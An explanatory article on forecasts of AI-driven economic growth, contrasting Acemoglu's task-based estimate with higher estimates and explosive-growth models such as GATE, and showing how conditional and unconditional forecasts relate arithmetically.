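# Conditional and unconditional forecasts of AI-driven economic growth

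## What a growth forecast states, and what it assumes

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, banks, official bodies and AI researchers have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to annual growth in economic output. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists fourteen of these estimates. They range from 0.07 percentage points a year, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), to 30% a year, in *GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI's simulation model of how AI might automate the world economy.

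An extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth for ten years would leave an economy about 0.7% larger than it would otherwise be. Ten years of 30% annual growth would leave it nearly fourteen times its starting size.

Acemoglu estimated what AI with roughly today's abilities would save on the tasks it can profitably take over within ten years, while Epoch AI estimated how world output would change if machines eventually did every task that people do. Someone can consistently believe both that current AI would add 0.07 points a year and that fully replacing human labour would bring growth of 30%. Their forecast for the next ten years should depend on how likely full replacement is, and neither figure includes that probability.

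### Output, productivity, levels and rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change after adjusting for inflation. Gross world product, which GATE simulates, is the sum of all countries' GDP. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US GDP growth since 1947 at about 3% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters now expect less, with typical baselines of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other groups.

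A growth figure can be the total growth rate or the amount AI adds to it, and tables sometimes mix the two. Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points is an addition to whatever growth would have happened anyway. GATE's 30% is the total growth rate of the world economy, although Cunningham lists it under "excess" growth. Subtracting the recent world average of about 3% that Epoch AI uses leaves an addition of about 27 points. This correction barely changes the gap between the two estimates, but it matters for smaller claims. For example, "AI will bring 3% growth" and "AI will add three points to growth" are very different predictions.

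Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. The standard accounting splits output growth like this:

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth of capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. The remainder, $g_A$, is TFP growth, the part of output growth that added machines and hours do not explain. Acemoglu's 0.07 is a TFP figure from an early version of his paper; in the published version it is 0.064, or at most 0.66% over the ten years. His GDP estimate is higher, at 0.93–1.16% over the same period, because he expects firms to invest more as productivity rises.

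A one-off rise in the level of output also differs from a lasting rise in its growth rate, though the two can look the same over a single decade. Cunningham quotes an example from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In it, AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the economy's value, so output ends up 18% higher. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.7 points of extra growth a year. After that, the economy stays richer but grows at its old pace. If AI also speeds up innovation and so permanently adds one point a year, the extra growth is about 2.7 points a year in the first decade and one point a year afterward. If productivity would have grown by 1.5% a year anyway, then after twenty years it is up by about a third without AI, by close to 60% with the level effect alone, and by nearly 100% with both.

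Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over ten years. He adds up the cost savings on a fixed set of tasks, and nothing in his calculation keeps growth higher after firms have made those savings.

### AGI, full automation and explosive growth

The larger figures concern AI much more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, so two forecasts of growth "given AGI" may assume quite different worlds. Karger and colleagues use the term for systems that outdo the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers whose jobs are not very physical. Acemoglu uses it for AI that can perform essentially all human tasks. In Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, the parameter "AGI training requirements" is the computing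 effort needed to train AI that can automate every task. An economy with AGI might still need people to nurse, cook and lay pipes under Karger and colleagues' definition, but not under Epoch AI's.

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task that people do, at competitive cost. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, an essay on GATE's results, Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out that the model counts automation as full once AI can do every task, which may be before firms have handed every task over. Regulation, habit and the cost of reorganising a business could keep people at work for years afterwards.

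Explosive growth means growth about ten times the recent rate. Potlogea and Ho use the common threshold of 30% a year for world output. At that rate the world economy doubles about every two years and eight months, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. Cunningham's summary of a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh describes a tenfold acceleration, but only to 18% a year, because Korinek and Suh start from the slower growth of advanced economies. Their result is explosive by the tenfold definition but falls short of the 30% threshold.

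### Four kinds of statement

A *current-AI estimate* projects the gains from AI with roughly today's abilities. Acemoglu calls his own calculation an illustrative exercise. He leaves out the possibility that AI transforms scientific research because, he says, advances on that scale seem unlikely within ten years. Readers who share that judgement can treat his number as close to a prediction, but otherwise it covers only the futures in which AI improves little. People who quote only the number usually leave out that judgement.

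An *unconditional forecast* is what a forecaster expects all things considered, with every possible path of AI weighted by its probability. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast US growth this way, based on their overall views about AI and every other trend and shock. The median forecast in each group surveyed was 2.5% a year.

A *conditional forecast* is what a forecaster expects if a stated condition holds. The same survey described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and asked economists to forecast growth under it. The median answer was 3.5%. This forecast is separate from how likely economists think the scenario is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the newsletter summary that shares the paper's title, reports that they gave it a 14% chance on average.

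Conditional forecasts can also be probabilities. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who later worked on GATE, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Without that condition, a 50% forecast would be a much stronger claim. A reader who accepted their estimate but thought such AI only 60% likely to arrive in time would put the chance of explosive growth from it at about 30%.

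A *model run* is the growth path that a model yields for chosen parameter values, and it is not by itself anyone's forecast. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts and says they do not represent its own forecasts. That label is fair as long as the conditions include the model itself. The conditions are then that AI will eventually be able to do every task, that investors are certain of this today (the default setting), that the equations describe the real economy, and that the parameter values are about right.

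GATE's builders do not hold all of these assumptions themselves. In the default run, output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, call "extremely unlikely". Erdil, another of the builders, has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years, a remark Cunningham prints beneath his summary of the model. Potlogea and Ho advise against extreme confidence in either direction, but their examples exclude almost nobody: odds below 1% or above 99% that growth of more than 30% a year is possible by the end of the century.

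### The arithmetic that links them

Pick a condition, say full automation by 2035. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gives it, $g_1$ the growth she expects if it holds, and $g_0$ the growth she expects if it does not. Her unconditional forecast has to be

$$E[g] = p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0$$

This is the rule for averaging over two possibilities, and it contains no economics. With three or more scenarios, it has a term for each. Anyone with an unconditional forecast is therefore committed to some combination of $p$, $g_1$ and $g_0$, even if she has never written them down.

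A model run that assumes full automation is at most a candidate for $g_1$. A current-AI estimate, added to ordinary growth, is a candidate for only part of $g_0$, because $g_0$ also covers futures in which AI gets much better but still can't do everything. If someone accepts both of the figures at the start, expects 30% growth with full automation and 2.07% without it, and gives full automation a 10% chance, she should expect 4.9% growth. That number is consistent with both Acemoglu's and Epoch AI's figures, though neither of them published it.

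Erdil's two reasons for not adopting his own model's output fit the same formula. He expects growth of that kind to come later, which lowers $p$ for the next ten years. (He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't expect AI to be able to fully replace a remote worker until around 2045.) He also thinks the model may be wrong, which affects $g_1$.

Anna and Ben, two hypothetical forecasters, agree about what full automation would do but disagree about whether it will come. A second hypothetical pair, Clara and David, disagree only about what it would do.

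| Forecaster | Probability of full automation | Growth with it | Growth without it | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Clara | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| David | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |

Anna's sum is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9, and Clara's is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Ben and David hold identical views.

The headline gap is about eight points in both pairs, but it has different causes, which the last column doesn't show. Anna and Ben disagree about AI, so evidence on how quickly machines are gaining abilities should bring them closer, and they would agree if full automation arrived. Clara and David disagree about economics, and full automation would widen their gap from eight points to sixteen. Evidence on how far land, energy, regulation and the time it takes to build things would limit output once labour was plentiful might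 help narrow it.

Similar forecasts can also hide disagreement. Anna and Clara publish almost the same number, but Anna thinks full automation would transform the economy and probably won't happen by 2035, while Clara thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then and expects it to add two points to growth. If Clara and David both cut their probability of full automation to 5%, their forecasts would fall to 2.1% and 2.9%, less than a point apart, but they would still disagree by sixteen points about its effect on growth.

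Surveys usually report medians, but the formula holds for probability-weighted averages and generally fails for medians. Suppose, for simplicity, that Anna is certain what growth would be with full automation and what it would be without it. Her median forecast is then 2%, because she sees a 95% chance that full automation won't happen, while her expected growth is 2.9%. If she raised her probability of full automation to 40%, her median would still be 2%, but her expected growth would be 9.2%. A forecaster can therefore give fast growth a substantial probability without changing her median.

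People who try to explain why published forecasts differ tend to pick one of these causes or mix several together. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the differences, as with Anna and Ben, to AI researchers anticipating AGI when most economists do not. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces them to three disputes: which tasks AI can automate, how fast institutions will let it in, and whether it can automate discovery. The dispute about tasks is largely about $p$, the one about institutions is largely about $g_1$, and the one about discovery could be about either. Both works also plot the forecasts as GDP paths on a single chart that includes both current-AI estimates and model runs. Such a chart cannot show which explanation is right, because that requires $p$ and $g_1$ from the same forecaster.

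## Ten-year estimates based on current AI

Most economists' figures for the next ten years come from multiplying two estimates, the share of the economy's work that AI will do or speed up and how much cheaper that work will become. Several later studies borrowed Acemoglu's version of this calculation. Some of them used different numbers and got larger answers, in some cases ten times his or more.

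### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

Acemoglu models production as a set of tasks, such as answering a complaint or checking an invoice, done by people or machines. In his model, AI can raise productivity by taking over a task (automation), helping a worker do it better or faster (complementarity), making machines better at tasks they already do, or creating new tasks. His estimate counts automation and complementarity. He leaves out improvements to already automated tasks because generative AI affects different work from earlier machines, and he discusses new tasks separately, noting that some, such as making deepfakes, do harm.

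To get from tasks to the whole economy he uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose a task accounts for 2% of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce about 0.2% more with the same labour and capital. Adding up over all tasks gives

$$\Delta \ln \mathrm{TFP} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, c_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is task $i$'s share of spending before AI arrives and $c_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. Firms will also rearrange their work to use more of whatever has become cheap. But they had already chosen a mix that suited the old prices, so a small rearrangement adds almost nothing, and the formula can ignore it. For large cost falls the formula is only an approximation, and it supposes that markets were efficient to begin with.

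If every affected task gets the same average saving, the sum reduces to four factors:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{labour-cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

### How the calculation reaches 0.66%

A task is "exposed" if AI could do it or substantially speed it up. Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in US occupations for exposure, partly using GPT-4. Acemoglu weighted each occupation by its share of US wages and found that 20% of labour tasks are exposed.

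AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the person who does it now. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that computer vision, software that interprets images, would pay for itself in 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied their figure to all tasks exposed to AI, so he estimated that AI would profitably affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks within ten years.

For the saving on each task he averaged two studies of generative AI at work, one by Noy and Zhang and one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and got 27%. That is a saving on labour, and labour is only part of what a task costs. Using the labour shares of the industries concerned, which average 53.5%, he converted it into a 14.4% saving on total cost. The whole calculation is then

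$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66% over ten years. The Acemoglu draft of April 2024 had 0.71%. A labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% reproduces the older figure, so the revision doesn't seem to reflect any change of mind about AI.

His GDP estimate of 0.93–1.16% assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to productivity. If firms instead invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation, the upper bound rises to about 1.4–1.56%. He adds that this extra output makes nobody better off, because the investment behind it comes out of consumption.

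Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. He guesses that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. These guesses lower the estimated TFP gain to 0.53% and the GDP gain to 0.90%. He calls the assumptions behind the split between easy and hard tasks speculative.

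### Ten times the answer from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different inputs into the formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and switches to Aghion and Bunel's inputs one row at a time.

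| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all point the same way and they multiply.

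The largest difference, in the exposed share, comes from two ways of measuring exposure and has little to do with future progress. Eloundou and colleagues looked at tasks and got 19.9%, and a similar study by Gmyrek and colleagues got 18.5% for advanced countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the abilities that jobs require and got about 60% for the United States. Aghion and Bunel chose the 60%, but acknowledged that it is a share of tasks and that they assume the share of GDP is similar. This looks like the weakest of their inputs. Changing only this input, to 20%, lowers their estimate to about 0.23 points a year.

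Their case on the profitable share is stronger. The 23% is based on current costs, so keeping it for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had also calculated the share with falling costs. If costs fell by 22% a year, which is Besiroglu and Hobbhahn's estimate of the recent decline in the cost of computing, AI would pay for itself in about half of exposed tasks within ten years. If they fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

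Acemoglu considers cheaper computing in the published paper and reports that his total stays around 0.9%. If his other inputs are unchanged, that corresponds to a profitable share of about 31%, well below Aghion and Bunel's 50%.

The estimated saving per task depends on which trials are averaged. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of 40% in one study and 14% in another. Aghion and Bunel point out that the 14% is the gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant, and that the gain later settled at 25–30%. With 25% in place of 14%, the two studies average about 33%. Aghion and Bunel reach 40% by adding a study by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers gained 55.8%. Acemoglu leaves that study out of his main estimate because he doubts that gains of this size would apply broadly.

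Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining all the lowest and then all the highest inputs they found in the literature. They also make an estimate from past technologies, which needs no task data. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when factories electrified in the 1920s, and in the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with the spread of information technology after 1995. If AI has the same effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. In both cases growth later fell below its starting rate, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to end too once the whole economy has adopted it.

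### Goldman Sachs, the OECD and Penn Wharton

Three other widely quoted sources are the bank Goldman Sachs, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The figures below come from Cunningham's collection of forecasts.

| Source | Quantity | Period | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | Ten years after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 points a year |
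| OECD, 2024 | US TFP | Next decade | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity in the most exposed G7 countries | Next decade | 0.4–1.3 points a year |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US productivity and GDP | To 2035 | 1.5% in total, about 0.15 points a year |

Goldman's ten-year forecast period has no fixed starting date. Its economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, observe that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Their forecast is therefore conditional on widespread adoption. If adoption became widespread only halfway through a decade, and AI added nothing before then, AI would add an average of about 0.75 percentage points a year over that decade. People often quote the figure without this condition, as Acemoglu does in his introduction.

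Briggs and Kodnani also assume that AI can handle tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and they leave out outdoor and physical work. Businesses adopt more AI over the ten years they consider, but the limit on what it can do stays the same.

The OECD's researchers assume a 30% cost saving per task and use a model with many industries to estimate the effect on the whole economy. When one industry becomes more productive, its customers' costs also fall, which increases the total gain. But industries where AI helps little may come to make up more of the economy, which would lower the average gain. The 2024 study estimates that AI would add 0.4–0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States. The 2025 study covers all the G7 countries and estimates gains of up to 1.3 points for those most exposed to AI, such as the United States and Britain.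 Gains in several of the others are up to 50% smaller, because industries like finance make up less of their economies and they may adopt AI more slowly.

Penn Wharton's estimate is much closer to Acemoglu's. It uses the same 23% for the share of exposed tasks that AI will ever profitably automate, but assumes that AI will improve at those tasks, raising the labour-cost saving from about 25% now to 40% over the coming decades. Penn Wharton projects that AI's contribution to annual growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that GDP in 2075 will be only 3.7% higher than it would be without AI.

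### Whether the estimates assume that AI stops improving

Hulten's theorem can account for progress in AI, since anyone who expects better AI can enter larger numbers. The common objection that current-AI estimates assume AI won't improve therefore applies to their inputs rather than to the theorem.

The objection is partly wrong about Acemoglu's exposure estimate. He states in a footnote that the ratings reflect anticipated improvements in AI, including software that developers will build on top of language models, so his 20% figure covers more than what ChatGPT could do in 2024. But the ratings aren't tied to dates, and he keeps the list of exposed tasks fixed over the ten years.

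The objection is right about the saving per task. The 27% figure comes from trials of early generative AI tools, and he holds it constant for a decade before arguing that it should be lower. His main estimate assumes that AI spreads to more work but does it no better than those early tools did.

Acemoglu gives reasons for some of these choices, including his view that AI won't transform science within ten years. His introduction mentions that some experts expect AI to be able to do essentially all human tasks soon, but he doesn't assign this a probability or include it in his estimate. Even so, his summary describes TFP gains as "predicted" to be less than 0.53%, which reads as an unconditional forecast.

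Aghion and Bunel assume that AI gets cheaper but hardly more capable. As computing costs fall, firms hand over more of the tasks exposed to AI, but the share of tasks that are exposed stays at 60%. They suggest that their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. They also note that it could be too high, because a few large technology firms control the data and computing power that AI needs, and weak competition could hold growth back.

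Cunningham reports that Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe over five years instead of ten, because the framework doesn't capture AI's longer-term effects. They estimated a total gain of about 1%. The assumption that the technology stays roughly constant is easier to defend over five years, though with AI even that may be too long.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb brought a one-off rise in the level of productivity, while some other inventions have had longer-lived effects on growth. The task formula can capture only a one-off rise. The formula is a sensible way to value tools that people have already tried at work, but Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question, and workplace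 trials cannot settle it.

### Estimates that let the inputs grow

Some estimates from 2026 are well above Acemoglu's. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors base theirs on investment in software, data and other intangible assets. They conclude that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to Haskel's summary for a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, cites an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from the AI company Anthropic, which also used the task framework and drew on records of how people use its Claude models.

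*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, tests the fixed inputs most directly. It uses the same theorem but assumes that AI reaches more tasks, spreads further within each task and, in two of its three scenarios, produces larger cost savings each time it is used. The table gives the paper's assumptions for 2030, with cost savings converted from logarithms to percentages, and its results relative to an economy without AI. The TFP figures are those the MIT Stone Center lists.

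| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | Share of that work done with AI | Cost saving | TFP gain by 2030 | GDP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32% |

The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and produces nearly the same TFP gain, but in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, the gain averages 2.1 percentage points a year, about thirty times his figure. Most of the increase comes from wider use and larger savings, and surprisingly little comes from the larger share of tasks that AI affects. The three values for that share, from 20% to 50%, all lie within the range that Eloundou and colleagues gave in the study Acemoglu used for his 20%.

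Korinek and colleagues roughly put AI's reach in mid-2026 at 14% of tasks and its use at 10% of the work within them. Combined with their starting assumptions about savings and a 60% labour share, these estimates imply that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25–0.4%, between a third and three-fifths of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. The 10% is a judgement from surveys of firms, and the savings are assumptions that draw on trials, so the TFP figure is not a measurement. But if the estimates are roughly right, AI will pass Acemoglu's total well within the ten years unless adoption stalls.

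Their results partly support Acemoglu's view on science. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, partly because physical work still slows researchers. They caution that their estimate is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways automated research could speed up automation.

Korinek and colleagues also match published estimates to their scenarios, but differences in horizon make this difficult. They match Goldman's 1.5 points to the substantial scenario, although Goldman's ten-year period may not have begun by 2030. They also match a Penn Wharton paper by Arnon and Smetters to that scenario, but the Penn Wharton brief that Cunningham quotes projects GDP only 1.5% higher by 2035, which is closer to the modest scenario.

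They say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities, and none can be calculated from the task formula.

The formula also cannot describe an economy that no longer needs human labour. Suppose AI could do every task, was always profitable to use, and cut labour costs by 100%. With Acemoglu's labour share of 53.5%, the formula then gives a TFP gain of 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year over ten years. This is the maximum, because AI can save at most what employers now spend on labour. The formula has no term for what happens afterward, when machines that do all the work can also build more machines.

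## Growth models that assume AI replaces most human labour

If machines could do every job, an economy could enlarge its workforce by investing in more machines. Most of the very high growth figures come from models built on this idea. The models differ in how much work machines take over, how soon, and whether machines also speed up research.

### Machines that investment can multiply

Adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings diminishing returns. Davidson (2021) illustrates this with laptops in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The first extra laptops make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. If AI could do the users' work, investors could keep adding laptops and AI workers together.

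The simplest model of such an economy makes output proportional to capital:

$$Y = A K$$

Here $K$ is the value of all machines, including AI, and $A$ is what a dollar of them produces in a year. People save and invest a share $s$ of output, and a share $d$ of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore changes by $sAK - dK$ a year. Dividing by $K$ gives its growth rate, and output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to capital:

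$$g = sA - d$$

In an ordinary economy, $A$ falls as capital accumulates and the supply of workers stays limited, until saving is only enough to replace the capital that wears out. When machines also supply the labour, $A$ can stay constant and growth can continue. The table shows the formula's results for four fully automated economies.

| Saving rate | Output per dollar of capital | Depreciation | Growth |
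|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.36 | 6% | 3% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 0.90 | 6% | 16.5% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 6% | 30% |

Full automation alone does not determine the growth rate, which also depends on saving and the cost of machines. A forecast of 3% growth in a fully automated economy may be wrong about either of these, but it is not self-contradictory.

The cost of an AI worker largely determines $A$. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how low it would have to be. In their model, investors can build either AI workers or ordinary capital, and technology never improves. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

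$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where $c$ is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. They assume that such a system needs about as much computing as a human brain, which they put at $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices that came to about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past.

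These numbers imply an $A$ of 1.5, since $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.3$. Erdil and Besiroglu ignore depreciation in the main calculation, although computers wear out or become obsolete quickly. They add that with depreciation of 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. This is consistent with the formula, since $0.4 \times 1.5 - 0.3 = 0.3$.

The case for explosive growth depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. At $10^{16}$ operations a second, the high end of the range Erdil and Besiroglu consider, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price, but they expect hardware to get cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, as they assume, it will fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

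The estimate of $15,000 per AI worker also leaves out robots. The paper mentions that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would be about $115,000, and the required saving rate would be 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and robots may become much cheaper, but an economy also has to build things, so the $15,000 estimate applies to office work.

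### More research effort, more ideas

With a constant $A$, growth can be fast but doesn't accelerate. It would accelerate if machines also did research, because better technology would let the same capital produce more, and some of the extra output would pay for more research.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations, in which $A$ now stands for the level of technology and $I$ for investment in research:

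$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\phi$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly extra research effort runs into diminishing returns. Growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that $\lambda/\phi$ is about 0.32 for the US economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1%. The condition still holds if doubling all the machines doubles output, because $\beta$ is then 1 and the sum is 1.32. It would hold for any $\beta$ above 0.68. So even if ideas are getting harder to find, that does not by itself rule out acceleration, provided that AI can replace researchers as well as other workers.

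Davidson uses history to support the same mechanism. For most of the past, new ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred to reach 3%. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore this feedback loop because an economy could again turn extra output into extra workers.

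The historical evidence is weak. Davidson acknowledges that the ancient data are very uncertain and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In his summary of the study, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he adds that most papers on long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. That explanation gives less reason to expect AI to cause another acceleration.

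There is also the mathematical objection that output in many of these models becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that such a model could still be informative before the economy reaches them. That is reasonable, but the equations don't show where the limits are, and growth could reach one at 10% as easily as at 100%.

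### Fast growth before full automation

A third mechanism works even if AI never does everything and never speeds up research. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine that AI supplies practically unlimited work on some tasks while people move to the rest. If $f$ is the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is negative, and the more negative it is, the more the slowest tasks hold back the others. The table gives the formula's results for three values of each, including GATE's default $\rho$ of −0.65.

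| Tasks AI cannot do cheaply | Output multiple, ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 34 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 345 | 100 | 32 |

These are one-time rises in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A hundredfold rise would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, or 12% if it took forty. An eightfold rise would mean growth below the 30% threshold even if it took only ten years.

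Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their least robust argument. The supply of AI labour is limited, and if AI raised the work going into each task by at most tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force of 165 million.

The values of $\rho$ are uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates equivalent to $\rho$ between −1.2 and −0.14, but these measure how easily capital substitutes for labour across the US economy. How easily one task substitutes for another may be quite different, and Epoch AI notes that there is very little evidence on this.

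### What each work assumes and how likely it considers it

The table shows the main results. Korinek and Suh's figures come from Cunningham's summary of their 2024 paper, and GATE's come from Potlogea and Ho.

| Work | Condition | Date of the condition | Growth result | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI can do any job that people can do remotely | By 2080 | Over 30% a year, starting before 2100 | 60% if the condition holds; about 30% overall |
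| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can substitute for labour on most or all tasks | By 2100 | 30% a year or more | About 50% for the automation and the growth together |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation | Within 20 years | About 18% a year | None |
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation | Within 5 years | Output doubles every four years | None |
| GATE, default run | AI can do 30% of tasks | Follows from investment in the model | Possibly over 20% a year | None |
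| GATE, default run | AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Follows from investment in the model | 30% a year | None |

Later works have misreported both of the probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as the chance of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but his appendix shows that it is unconditional. He gives a 45% chance that developers build a "virtual worker" by 2080, a date he chose to leave growth time to build up before 2100. If they do, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 60%: an 80% chance that such AI tends to cause it, times a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck stops it. He also allows a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI. The total is

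$$0.45 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.02 \approx 0.28$$

which he rounds to 30%. If 30% were the conditional probability, his overall figure would be only about 15%.

Davidson says that on a different day he might have put the number anywhere from 15% to 60%, and his summary puts it at around 25%. He gives the highest probability, about 40%, to growth in output per person staying below 1.5% a year, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

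Karger and colleagues misread Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% in the same way, as conditional on AI that can broadly substitute for labour. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to both widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by 2100, so their figure already allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. Someone who multiplied the 50% by a 60% chance of such AI would count that possibility twice. If Erdil and Besiroglu thought such AI was 60% likely, their conditional probability of explosive growth would be about 83%. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also mentions odds "slightly better than even" in a sentence that could be read as conditional or unconditional.

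Both probabilities cover the period to 2100, and they are of little use for forecasting the next ten years. In 2021 Davidson was somewhat sceptical of explosive growth within two decades, because the economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of it in US data and found few. Five of Nordhaus's seven tests suggested the economy wasn't moving towards explosive growth, and extrapolating the other two put it around 2100. Davidson replies that data on machine learning might give earlier warning than national statistics. Nordhaus's data also stop in 2014, long before the current AI boom.

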